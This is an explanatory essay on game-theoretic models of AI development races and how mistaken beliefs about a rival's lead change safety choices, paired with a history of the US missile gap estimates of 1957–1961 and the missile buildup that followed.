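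*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same kind of contest function to two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It replaces decisiveness with technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), which equals 1/m. A country that observes a moratorium has a safety level of 1, and one that races is assumed to have 0.85. A country that races while an equal rival pauses therefore gains a lead of 0.15, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 71% at m = 6, but only to 54% at m = 1. Because the 0.85 is an assumption, the example illustrates how much the benefit of racing depends on uncertainty but doesn't measure how uncertain AI development is.

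Developers would still have some reasons to race if decisiveness were low. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest between developers from two other influences on their speed: how heavily they discount the future, and each developer's disregard for part of the danger it creates for others. Either could lead a developer to hurry even if cutting safety hardly helped it beat a rival.

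Nobody appears to have measured m for frontier AI. Estimating it would require records of how much time and compute developers spend on precautions, and of how often the developer that seemed to be ahead reached the next major capability first. Decisiveness may also change during the race, as it perhaps did with the atomic bomb. It could rise once the teams know how to build the system and differ only in how much work they have left. Developers may also disagree about how decisive a lead is. A team that thinks a small lead will settle the race has reason to cut its safety precautions, even if luck will decide the winner.

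## What happens in the models when a belief about the gap is false?

In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams may not know the gap between them, but they never hold false beliefs about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that overestimating a rival may lead a state to take more risk than it would with full information, citing Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. But Stafford and colleagues describe their own model as assuming that each side knows the other's capability.

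It is still possible to put a false belief into the 2013 model by hand and see what follows.

### One race, several beliefs

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Enmity is e = 1, the top score always wins, and the true gap in capability is 0.6. With public information and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap, up to a maximum of 1. A mistaken leader applies the same rule to the gap it believes exists. The laggard knows the true gap and can predict the leader's choice.

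| Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.6 | Leader | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | Laggard | Just under 0.01 | About 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Laggard | Just under 0.3 | About 0.7 |
| 1 or more | 1 | Laggard | Just under 0.4 | About 0.6 |

A leader that wrongly thinks the gap is 0.1 drops most of its precautions to hold off a rival that could not have caught it. The leader would have won with a safety level of 0.6, so the extra risk does not improve its chance of winning.

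A leader that thinks the gap is 0.9 when it is really 0.6 takes too many precautions to win. They set it back 0.9 points, so the laggard can get ahead by keeping its own safety just under 0.3. The leader's precautions are then wasted, because only the winner's count.

The fourth column also shows that a tiny overestimate is worse than a large one. If the leader overestimates the gap by 0.01, the laggard can win only by giving up nearly all safety, whereas an overestimate of 0.3 lets it win while keeping some. This sudden jump depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead always wins.

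The laggard in the table knows that the leader is mistaken. Suppose instead that it knows the true gap but expects the leader to know it too. It then expects to lose, and in the model a laggard that expects to lose takes no precautions at e = 1. This is normally harmless. But if the leader has chosen a safety level of 0.9, the laggard unexpectedly wins with a safety level of zero, and disaster is certain.

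An overestimate by the leader can lower the risk instead of raising it. If the true gap were 0.3, correct beliefs would give a risk of 0.7. But if the leader thought the gap was 0.9, a well-informed laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the risk would fall to about 0.4.

### Adding luck and doubt

The same exercise works in the version of the model with luck. The approximate risks below are for e = 0.9, m = 6 and a true gap of 0.4.

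| Gap the leader believes in | Risk if the laggard is unaware of the leader's error | Risk if the laggard knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

It is again dangerous for the leader to underestimate the gap, whatever the laggard knows. An overestimate by the leader does little harm if the laggard is unaware of it, and makes the race much safer if the laggard knows. A leader that believes the gap is 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.86. A laggard that foresees this has a fair chance of winning without extreme measures, so it raises its own safety level from 0.30 to 0.44.

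A leader that is merely unsure of the gap has a reason to act on the smaller estimate. In the race without luck at e = 1, a leader might think the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, it wins either way and has a 50% chance of a safe victory. If it chooses 0.7, it wins only when the gap is 0.7, so its chance of a safe victory falls to 35%. The average disaster risk is also slightly higher, at about 55% instead of 50%, because the laggard wins the other half of the races with very little safety.

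So an uncertain leader can be sensible to assume the worst about a rival. The assumption becomes harmful when it is far from the truth, as in the first row of the first table, and the leader treats it as fact.

### When the laggard is mistaken

Now suppose the leader correctly chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the laggard sees this but thinks the gap is only 0.2. The laggard expects to win with any safety level below 0.4, so it chooses one just under 0.4. But the gap is really 0.6, so the laggard loses. The leader's safety level is still 0.6, and the risk is still 0.4.

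The error matters only if a losing side can also cause a disaster. In the extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the winner's safety has weight γ and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. With γ = 0.75 and both sides' choices held fixed at 0.6 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, overall safety is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, so the risk is about 0.45.

False hope can lower or raise the risk, depending on what the laggard would otherwise have done. In the model at e = 1, a correctly informed laggard takes no precautions, which would give a risk of 0.55. False hope makes it more careful, because a side that expects to win wants its technology to work. But a real laggard that knew it was beaten might stop racing and take every precaution. The risk would then be 0.30, and false hope would raise it by half.

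A leader can even benefit from being underrated. If it knows that the laggard puts the gap at 0.2, it can take complete precautions, a safety level of 1, and still win. The laggard responds with a safety level just under 0.8, which it thinks is enough to win, and finishes 0.4 behind. This only works if the leader is right about the laggard's error, since a laggard that knew the true gap would overtake the leader.

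### When the laggard can wait

Every team in these examples has to race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues let each state wait until it understands the technology better. Knowledge has three levels, and a state may move up one level in each period by chance. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, a weaker and safer version if it has one, or nothing. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe.

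A laggard at the first level has only one version to deploy, which it understands poorly. If it catches up with a leader at the second level, it can deploy an equally capable version with less danger.

A simplified calculation shows when the laggard will gamble instead of waiting. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, and each attempt to deploy has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If an attempt has a 50% chance of ending the race, in either disaster or victory, one ending in five is a disaster. Gambling is then better than waiting if losing is worse than a one-in-five chance of disaster, which is true when e is above 0.2. If the laggard's technology is so weak that an attempt has only a 12% chance of ending the race, five endings in six are disasters, and gambling is better only when e is above about 0.83.

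In the full model, Stafford and colleagues also find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective. When either is lower, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. An extension without a perfectly safe level lets them compare gaps of different sizes. In that version, a large gap is the most dangerous state of the race if the laggard is hostile and capable, and the safest otherwise.

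These states never misjudge each other, but the results suggest what a laggard would do if it overestimated the gap. A hostile and capable laggard would be more likely to gamble at once, while a weaker or less hostile one would be more likely to hold back.

The most worrying error is to believe that the rival has already mastered the technology. A state that believes this expects to lose whatever it does. Stafford and colleagues assume that it then deploys its riskiest version. In their model this does no harm if the belief is true, because the rival is certain to win first, but it can do harm if the belief is false.

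Leaders can also wrongly expect a laggard to be reckless. In the model, a leader sometimes deploys early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster, so this mistake could lead it to take the risk of early deployment unnecessarily.

Players' positions in the race also affected their choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Unsafe development moved a player forward by 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, and the player with the most progress won a prize. Only players who came first or tied for first faced a setback, which did not affect their rivals. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would endanger a rival as well as themselves.

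### When the laggard can make a deal

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds the option of a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons. In the model, two states do research that brings steady benefits, occasionally causes accidents that hurt both, and may eventually produce a transformative AI. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

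The effect of the gap's size on the outcome depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind either accepts a deal or drops out without one. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.

If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. When the prize for transformative AI is also large, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to overtake, and the leader has too little reason to keep sharing with one that is too far behind to be a threat.

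Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a deal holds when the gap is between three and eight discoveries, and that the true gap is five. Several false beliefs could then wreck it:

- A laggard that thinks it is two discoveries behind refuses the deal and races.
- A laggard that thinks it is ten behind expects the leader to stop sharing, so it has no reason to stop its research.
- A leader that thinks it is ten ahead sees no need to share, and so starts the race that the deal would have prevented.

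When ordinary discoveries are worth little, the race can be safer if the laggard overestimates how far behind it is, because it then drops out or accepts a deal it would otherwise have refused.

Stafford and Trager also show that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. But their extensions concern whether each side can see that the other is keeping its promises. A state could check every promise and still misjudge how far ahead its rival was when the deal began.

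### False beliefs about what a rival will do

Two newer models deal with beliefs about a rival's behaviour rather than its capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh use a hypothetical firm with a false belief as a benchmark. This firm always believes that its rival is about to stop for good, so it overestimates the profit from developing further. It stops only when the danger outweighs even this overestimated profit.

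Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rational firms never go further than the mistaken firm if each sees at once when the other stops, but they can go just as far. With one set of values from the paper, a firm whose rival never gets started stops after about 1.9 units of development. The mistaken firm stops at about 3.5, as do two rational firms in one equilibrium. Reckless development is therefore weak evidence that the developers misjudged each other.

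In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm whose rival secretly starts racing holds a false belief until the new capability is discovered. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger is great enough, the firms can keep to a safe pace no matter how long detection takes, because racing would not benefit even a firm that was never caught.

*Racing to Ruin* also covers a more damaging doubt. Each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, and neither can tell which type the other is. The technology is dangerous enough that two rational firms would both rather stop immediately. Take a case in which racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and a firm needs two units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. With the other values from the paper's illustrations, the formulas give these results:

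| Each firm's belief that its rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They always race until disaster. |
| Between about 9% and 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster. |
| 50% | They race until disaster at most about 4% of the time. |

Both firms know how common each type is, so their doubts are correct on average. But when two rational firms face each other, extreme distrust is a mistake on both sides. Neither firm can discover the mistake, because a rational firm that races out of distrust behaves exactly like one that would never stop.

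## How did the United States come to believe in a missile gap?

On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union fired a rocket from Tyuratam, a new test range in Kazakhstan, towards the Kamchatka Peninsula some 3,500 nautical miles away. Five days later it announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October and a much heavier satellite on 3 November. Many Americans soon expected a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in the number of ICBMs ready to fire. Some forecasts ran to hundreds of Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union had only four in mid-1961.

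### Four launches and a forecast

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gives the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question. In December 1957 the agencies issued a special NIE, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957). They expected the first ten Soviet missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Before the tests, they had not expected the first ten until 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

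The evidence for an ICBM programme consisted mainly of four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the other two had also been satellite tests and that ICBM testing proper had not begun. Analysts estimated the rockets' power from the satellite weights Moscow had announced. They had some reason to trust these announcements, since earlier Soviet claims of this kind had generally reflected real performance.

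None of this showed how many missiles the Soviets were making. The figures of 100 and 500 described what Soviet factories, builders and training units could achieve. In August 1958 the agencies moved the dates back by about six months but kept the numbers. In that estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. They warned in a footnote that the numbers were arbitrary measures of capacity, not probable stockpiles. But they also wrote that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force as early as practicable, so readers could easily mistake the capacity for a forecast.

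In a chapter of *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird, 2013), a CIA collection on the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers. The US Air Force assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, and by 1956 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but none in 25 to 29, which meant that the factory was building planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

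A 1968 internal CIA review, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), partly supports this. It lists the Soviet cutback in bombers among the influences on the estimates, because analysts presumed the effort had gone into missiles instead. Howard Stoertz, who wrote the review, had worked on Soviet estimates at the time.

### Khrushchev's boasts

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap. He bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way, which CIA analysts had accepted as fact by June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, as Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

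The bluff worked because outsiders could check so little. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no well-placed source in the missile programme. Khrushchev's boasts were also partly true, since the missile existed and the tests had mostly succeeded, but he lied about how many he had.

### From what the Soviets could do to what they would do

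The first sign that the forecast was wrong was the small number of Soviet missile tests. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM firings. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He concluded that the CIA was missing Soviet tests and told its director, Allen Dulles. An investigation found no evidence of missed tests. Over the next year the CIA slowly accepted the other explanation, that its count was correct and the Soviets were further from a large ICBM force than forecast.

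In August 1959 a panel of missile experts advising Dulles found that the Soviets had made 15 tests since its last meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort, but it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

For the estimate of February 1960, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies began trying to predict what the Soviets would probably build. They also began to count missiles on launchers, since a missile without a launcher was no immediate threat. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, had told Congress about the new approach in January, and some senators suspected the administration of changing the measure to make the gap disappear.

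To predict Soviet choices, the agencies calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need for various purposes, such as destroying American bomber bases. They also reasoned that an advantage would be most useful to the Soviets in 1961, because the United States would soon have missiles in hardened sites that were much more difficult to destroy. They estimated that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, which was 35 to 50 times the actual number.

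Confusing what the Soviets could build with what they would build explains the early estimates better than the later ones. By 1960 analysts were trying to forecast Soviet decisions, but they based their forecasts on what they thought a sensible Soviet planner would want. They did not know that the Soviets had decided, probably in 1958, to build very few of their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6. The missile was reliable but huge. It needed an enormous amount of support equipment and very cold liquid fuel that crews could not store in it for long. The Soviets kept testing it, and analysts took this as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

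### The estimates and the true numbers

The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers that the CIA later concluded the Soviets had, as given by Bird and Bird. The breakdown for August 1960 comes from a CIA memo of May 1961.

| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | Joint or CIA figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | About mid-1960 at the latest | 100 | Same | Same | 4 |
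| August 1958 | During 1960 | 100 | Same | Same | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Same as joint figure | 4 (mid-1961) |

The first two rows count missiles, and the others count launchers. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, puts the number deployed at the end of 1960 at two, but either figure is far below the forecasts. The agencies concluded in an October 1963 estimate that the Soviets had deployed the SS-6 at a single complex with four launchers. The State Department published that estimate as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

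The 1960 forecasts expressed uncertainty by giving ranges and noting dissents in footnotes, but no agency's range for mid-1961 came near the actual figure of four. Every agency wrongly expected a large Soviet force and was unsure only of its size.

### Who had a stake in the numbers?

Each military service had a financial reason to prefer certain estimates of the Soviet missile force. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, run by the Air Force, while a small one would leave more of the budget for the Army and the Navy. The Air Force's estimates were in fact higher than those of the Army and the Navy. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, argued the Air Force's case in public, and Lanphier's company stood to sell more missiles if he was right.

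These interests probably explain why the agencies' estimates differed, but not why all of them were too high. The CIA had no missile force to pay for, yet it still forecast 150 launchers. The Army and Navy had reason to guess low, but in February 1960 even they expected about 140. Kaplan notes that CIA analysts who had disproved the bomber gap still shared the Air Force's view of Soviet aims.

British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than American intelligence did, though it worked from very similar, perhaps even the same, raw material. The difference came largely from what analysts in the two countries assumed. For most of the period, the British did relatively poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, so they were not better at judging Soviet missiles in general.

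The Americans made the opposite mistake about those shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they expected the Soviets to have 250 launchers for medium-range missiles in mid-1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions, although some of these were for a newer missile with a longer range. Most of these weapons threatened Europe, and the agencies admitted in their October 1963 estimate that they still had trouble understanding why the Soviets had built so many. They had assumed that a rival with limited resources would give priority to weapons aimed at the United States.

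### When does finding nothing count as evidence?

In the spring of 1960 a working group from several agencies examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam, and classed four others as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a programme of 500 missiles would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen signs of anything so large.

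But analysts could not agree on what this meant. Most held that a lack of firm evidence did not prove there were no missiles. In the August 1960 estimate, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were rejecting negative evidence as insufficient and so making unrealistically high estimates. At the other extreme, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs showing no missiles could not disprove.

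A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there if the search was thorough. Suppose an analyst initially puts the probability of a large hidden force at 50%. If the search had a 30% chance of finding such a force, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 41%. If the search had a 90% chance, the probability falls to about 9%. The searches in 1960 were closer to the 30% case, so the majority could reasonably argue that the photographs didn't rule out a large hidden force. They had less justification for assuming that the unseen territory held 150 launchers.

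The agencies knew that their missile estimates had a weak basis. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) explained that bomber estimates rested mainly on good information about production and air units, while missile estimates depended much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the threat was so important and defence planners needed something to plan against.

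### Planes, satellites and a spy

The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. It photographed Tyuratam in August 1957 and later helped analysts understand Soviet test sites. But a plane could cover only narrow strips of an enormous country. The flights were also illegal and provocative, and President Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected ICBM base in the north, and no U-2 flew over the country again.

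The American Corona satellites could photograph far more ground than the U-2 could. The first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in less detail. A second, in December, photographed Plesetsk. Neither mission settled the argument, because much of the country was still unseen and analysts did not yet know exactly what an operational missile base looked like.

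Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM programme barely existed. He also passed on secret documents about how the Soviet missile forces worked. His word alone was not enough to overturn the estimates, and that June most of the agencies still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100.

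Another clue came in October 1960, when a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people, including Marshal Nedelin, the head of the missile forces. American analysts took months to work out what had happened. Tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing a smaller ICBM that could be stored with its fuel inside. They had built so few of their first ICBM because they were waiting for this better one.

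By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs showed bases under construction that closely resembled launch sites at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for. Many of the sites they had suspected turned out to be empty, while two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places nobody had suspected. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department published.

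Even then they had good coverage of only a little over half of the area where bases were most likely. The photographs, the tests and Penkovsky's reports persuaded them because all three fitted the same explanation. The Air Force was still unconvinced and put the number at about 50. It forecast about 250 for mid-1963, while the joint estimate forecast 75 to 125. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

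Satellites could show what the Soviets had built, but not what they would build next. Later in the 1960s the agencies made the opposite error, underestimating how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missile forces, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

### What did Kennedy know?

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let the Soviets get ahead in missiles. Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that Kennedy did not learn the truth until he took office. On 23 July 1960 Dulles briefed Kennedy at his home for more than two hours on topics that included Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. In October Kennedy was still telling television viewers that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s.

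The briefing need not have changed Kennedy's mind. The CIA's own forecast that summer was about 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while American plans in 1957 had provided for only 65 Atlas missiles by then. Anyone who compared those figures would have seen a gap without relying on the Air Force's estimates. Day grants that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much of the Soviet Union remained unseen. Thielmann is more critical, and thinks Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, but he too accepts that the official numbers were wrong at the time.

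Historians also disagree about what other senators knew. Kaplan writes that nobody in the Senate was aware of the wide disagreements between the agencies. But the same CIA collection describes a closed Senate hearing in January 1960 at which Dulles acknowledged that the Air Force expected more missiles than the other agencies did. Symington and Lyndon Johnson, soon to be Kennedy's running mate, both took part. Congress did not know about the U-2 before May 1960, however, so Eisenhower and Dulles could not explain one of their best reasons for playing down the gap. Eisenhower had also asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap.

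Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", while Kaplan thinks they had virtually no basis. Kaplan has the better case on the numbers, since the agencies admitted in 1958 that they had no direct evidence of production or deployment. But the belief that the Soviets had a working ICBM and wanted more was sound. In a review, Stoertz accepts that the estimates contributed to the scare but blames it mainly on the shock of Soviet success in 1957 and on public comparisons between forecasts of Soviet forces and American plans.

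Once in office, Kennedy had to explain why the gap had disappeared. In a recording that the JFK Library played at its *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tells him that the country had been led to believe a harmful "myth". In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser for a study of how the belief in a gap had arisen.

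## Did the imagined missile gap cause the American buildup?

The belief in a missile gap helped start the American missile buildup, but it cannot explain why the buildup continued after September 1961, when the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. That same month Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a 1967 force of Minuteman missiles, solid-fuel ICBMs that the Air Force kept in hardened underground silos, and Polaris missiles, which submarines could fire from under water. The United States went on to build almost exactly that force.

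### The buildup year by year

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. Its first ICBM, the Atlas, entered service in September 1959. The first Soviet ICBM went on duty four months later, as Thielmann notes for the Arms Control Association.

| Date | US estimate of Soviet ICBMs | American decisions |
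|---|---|---|
| 1957–1960 | Hundreds within a few years | The Eisenhower administration starts or speeds up about a dozen programmes. |
| Early 1961 | About 150 launchers by mid-1961 | McNamara recommends speeding up Polaris and building enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production. |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | McNamara proposes 100 more Minuteman missiles in silos, 50 mobile ones and six more Polaris submarines. |
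| December 1962 | Still far fewer than the US had | McNamara advises Kennedy to buy twice what any reasonable person would call necessary. |

The early 1961 decisions come from a budget review that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. The December 1962 advice comes from a recorded conversation that Michael Krepon quotes in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

The next table compares the two missile forces. The American figures up to 1964 come from *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. Those for 1961 are actual numbers, and the rest are planned. The ICBM totals for 1968 are from American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

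| Year | US ICBMs | US Polaris missiles | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 42 | 80 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 363 (planned) | 144 (planned) | 91 |
| Mid-1964 | 849 (planned) | 288 (planned) | 200–400 (US forecast) |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 656 | 858 |

### When did officials know?

In WGBH's television interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that after he took office, he and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, needed three or four weeks to find that the gap was in America's favour. The United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

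But bombers carried most of those warheads. McNamara remembered agreeing with the CIA, which then still expected the Soviet Union to have about 150 ICBM launchers by mid-1961. The United States had 42 in mid-1961. An official who trusted the CIA in February 1961 could therefore think the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons overall but behind in ICBMs. So the false estimate may still have influenced the decisions of early 1961.

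By late September it no longer could. McNamara's draft memorandum, which reached the White House shortly after 23 September, put the number of Soviet launchers at 25 to 50, somewhat above the new joint estimate, and described the Soviet buildup as deliberate, not a crash programme. He still proposed the purchases in the table. A White House aide listed the same purchases in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2*. McNamara also increased his planned bomber force that September, agreeing to keep more of the ageing B-47s after the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained about losing them.

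The force table in the memorandum implies that earlier budgets had already covered about 600 Minuteman missiles. The administration therefore ordered about 400 of the eventual 1,000 after the estimate fell. It could also have cancelled some of the 600, since it expected to have only 150 in place by mid-1963.

McNamara planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles for mid-1967. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) gives the same numbers for the force that existed that September, though all the Minuteman missiles were by then in silos. Other parts of the plan shrank, and the United States never deployed any of the 1,150 Skybolt missiles he had planned for its bombers.

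### Why did the buying continue?

McNamara explained the buildup as insurance in the same 1967 speech, in a passage quoted by a critical review of his book in The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961, he said, but it had the factories to build many more, and the United States did not know whether it would. With better information about Soviet plans, he argued, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. On this account, the United States built up because it was uncertain about future Soviet forces, not because it overestimated existing ones.

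The 1961 documents partly support him. The budget review recommended an "insurance philosophy", and at least 300 of the 1,200 to 1,700 targets that McNamara wanted to be able to hit in 1965 were Soviet ICBM sites. His list included about 200 to 500 hardened ICBM sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any.

But the need for insurance was a better argument for spare production capacity than for finished missiles. McNamara told Kennedy in the memorandum that the United States would notice a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. The United States was expanding its capacity to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, and a new missile would take about 26 months from order to silo. Even if the Air Force's worst forecast came true, the two sides would each have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, and the United States would have many more bombers and submarine missiles.

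The Air Force wanted far more missiles than McNamara did, asking for 600 Minuteman missiles in the 1963 budget and 2,600 by 1967. He calculated that the extra forces the Air Force and Navy wanted would cost about $10 billion over five years and achieve little. In his middle case for 1965, after a Soviet attack, either his proposed force or the larger one would destroy 80% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities.

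Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, suggested that McNamara would have bought fewer missiles if he had not also been fighting the Air Force over the B-70, an expensive new bomber. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that McNamara deserves the blame but accepts that the missiles were a concession to the Air Force for cancelling the bomber. Advice from the Army and Navy chiefs makes this more plausible. They recommended at most 100 more Minuteman missiles in silos and no mobile ones, so McNamara had their support for a smaller purchase, but he chose the full 100 and added 50 mobile missiles.

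By then the Air Force no longer needed a missile gap to justify its request. On 18 September its chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, complained in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that McNamara's calculations assumed an unrealistic Soviet threat, and noted that the agencies were revising their estimates significantly. He wanted the larger force anyway, partly so that the United States could strike first if it had unmistakable warning of an attack. A first strike is more likely to succeed against a weak rival, so for that purpose the rival's weakness is a reason to build more missiles.

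Kennedy also had a campaign promise to keep. When McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, the president's press secretary called this "absolutely wrong". Six weeks later Kennedy told Congress that the United States had not led the world in missile strength. In *The Weapons Culture*, which the review quotes, Ralph Lapp concluded that Kennedy found it politically necessary to buy more missiles than McNamara thought sufficient. If Lapp is right, the imagined gap caused part of the buildup because voters still believed in it, not because the officials who ordered the missiles did. But Lapp was inferring Kennedy's motive, and Kennedy could have had several.

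Decisions from earlier years had already committed $6.9 billion of the $8.9 billion that McNamara wanted for long-range nuclear forces in the 1963 budget.

Finally, the United States had a good reason to buy missiles regardless of how many the Soviet Union had. In early 1961 its deterrent depended almost entirely on bombers at about 60 unprotected bases, which a surprise attack could destroy. Missiles in silos and submarines were much more likely to survive. McNamara planned to cut the bomber force from 1,720 in 1961 to 710 in 1966 as the missiles arrived. Even without fear of a missile gap, a president might well have bought several hundred missiles.

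The false estimate therefore probably affected the start and speed of the buildup more than its final size. It is hard to be more exact, because nobody knows what Eisenhower or Kennedy would have ordered if the estimates had been right from the beginning.

### What the Soviet Union learned

The Soviet Union was actually the one behind in missiles, and its leaders knew it. Khrushchev had been relying on the Americans not knowing. In the autumn of 1961 he was also pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, so American officials had a reason to reveal what they knew.

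They also saw risks in doing so, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The news might look like a threat and drive the Soviets to catch up, and it would reveal how good American intelligence had become. The lower figures soon leaked to the press. On 21 October Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

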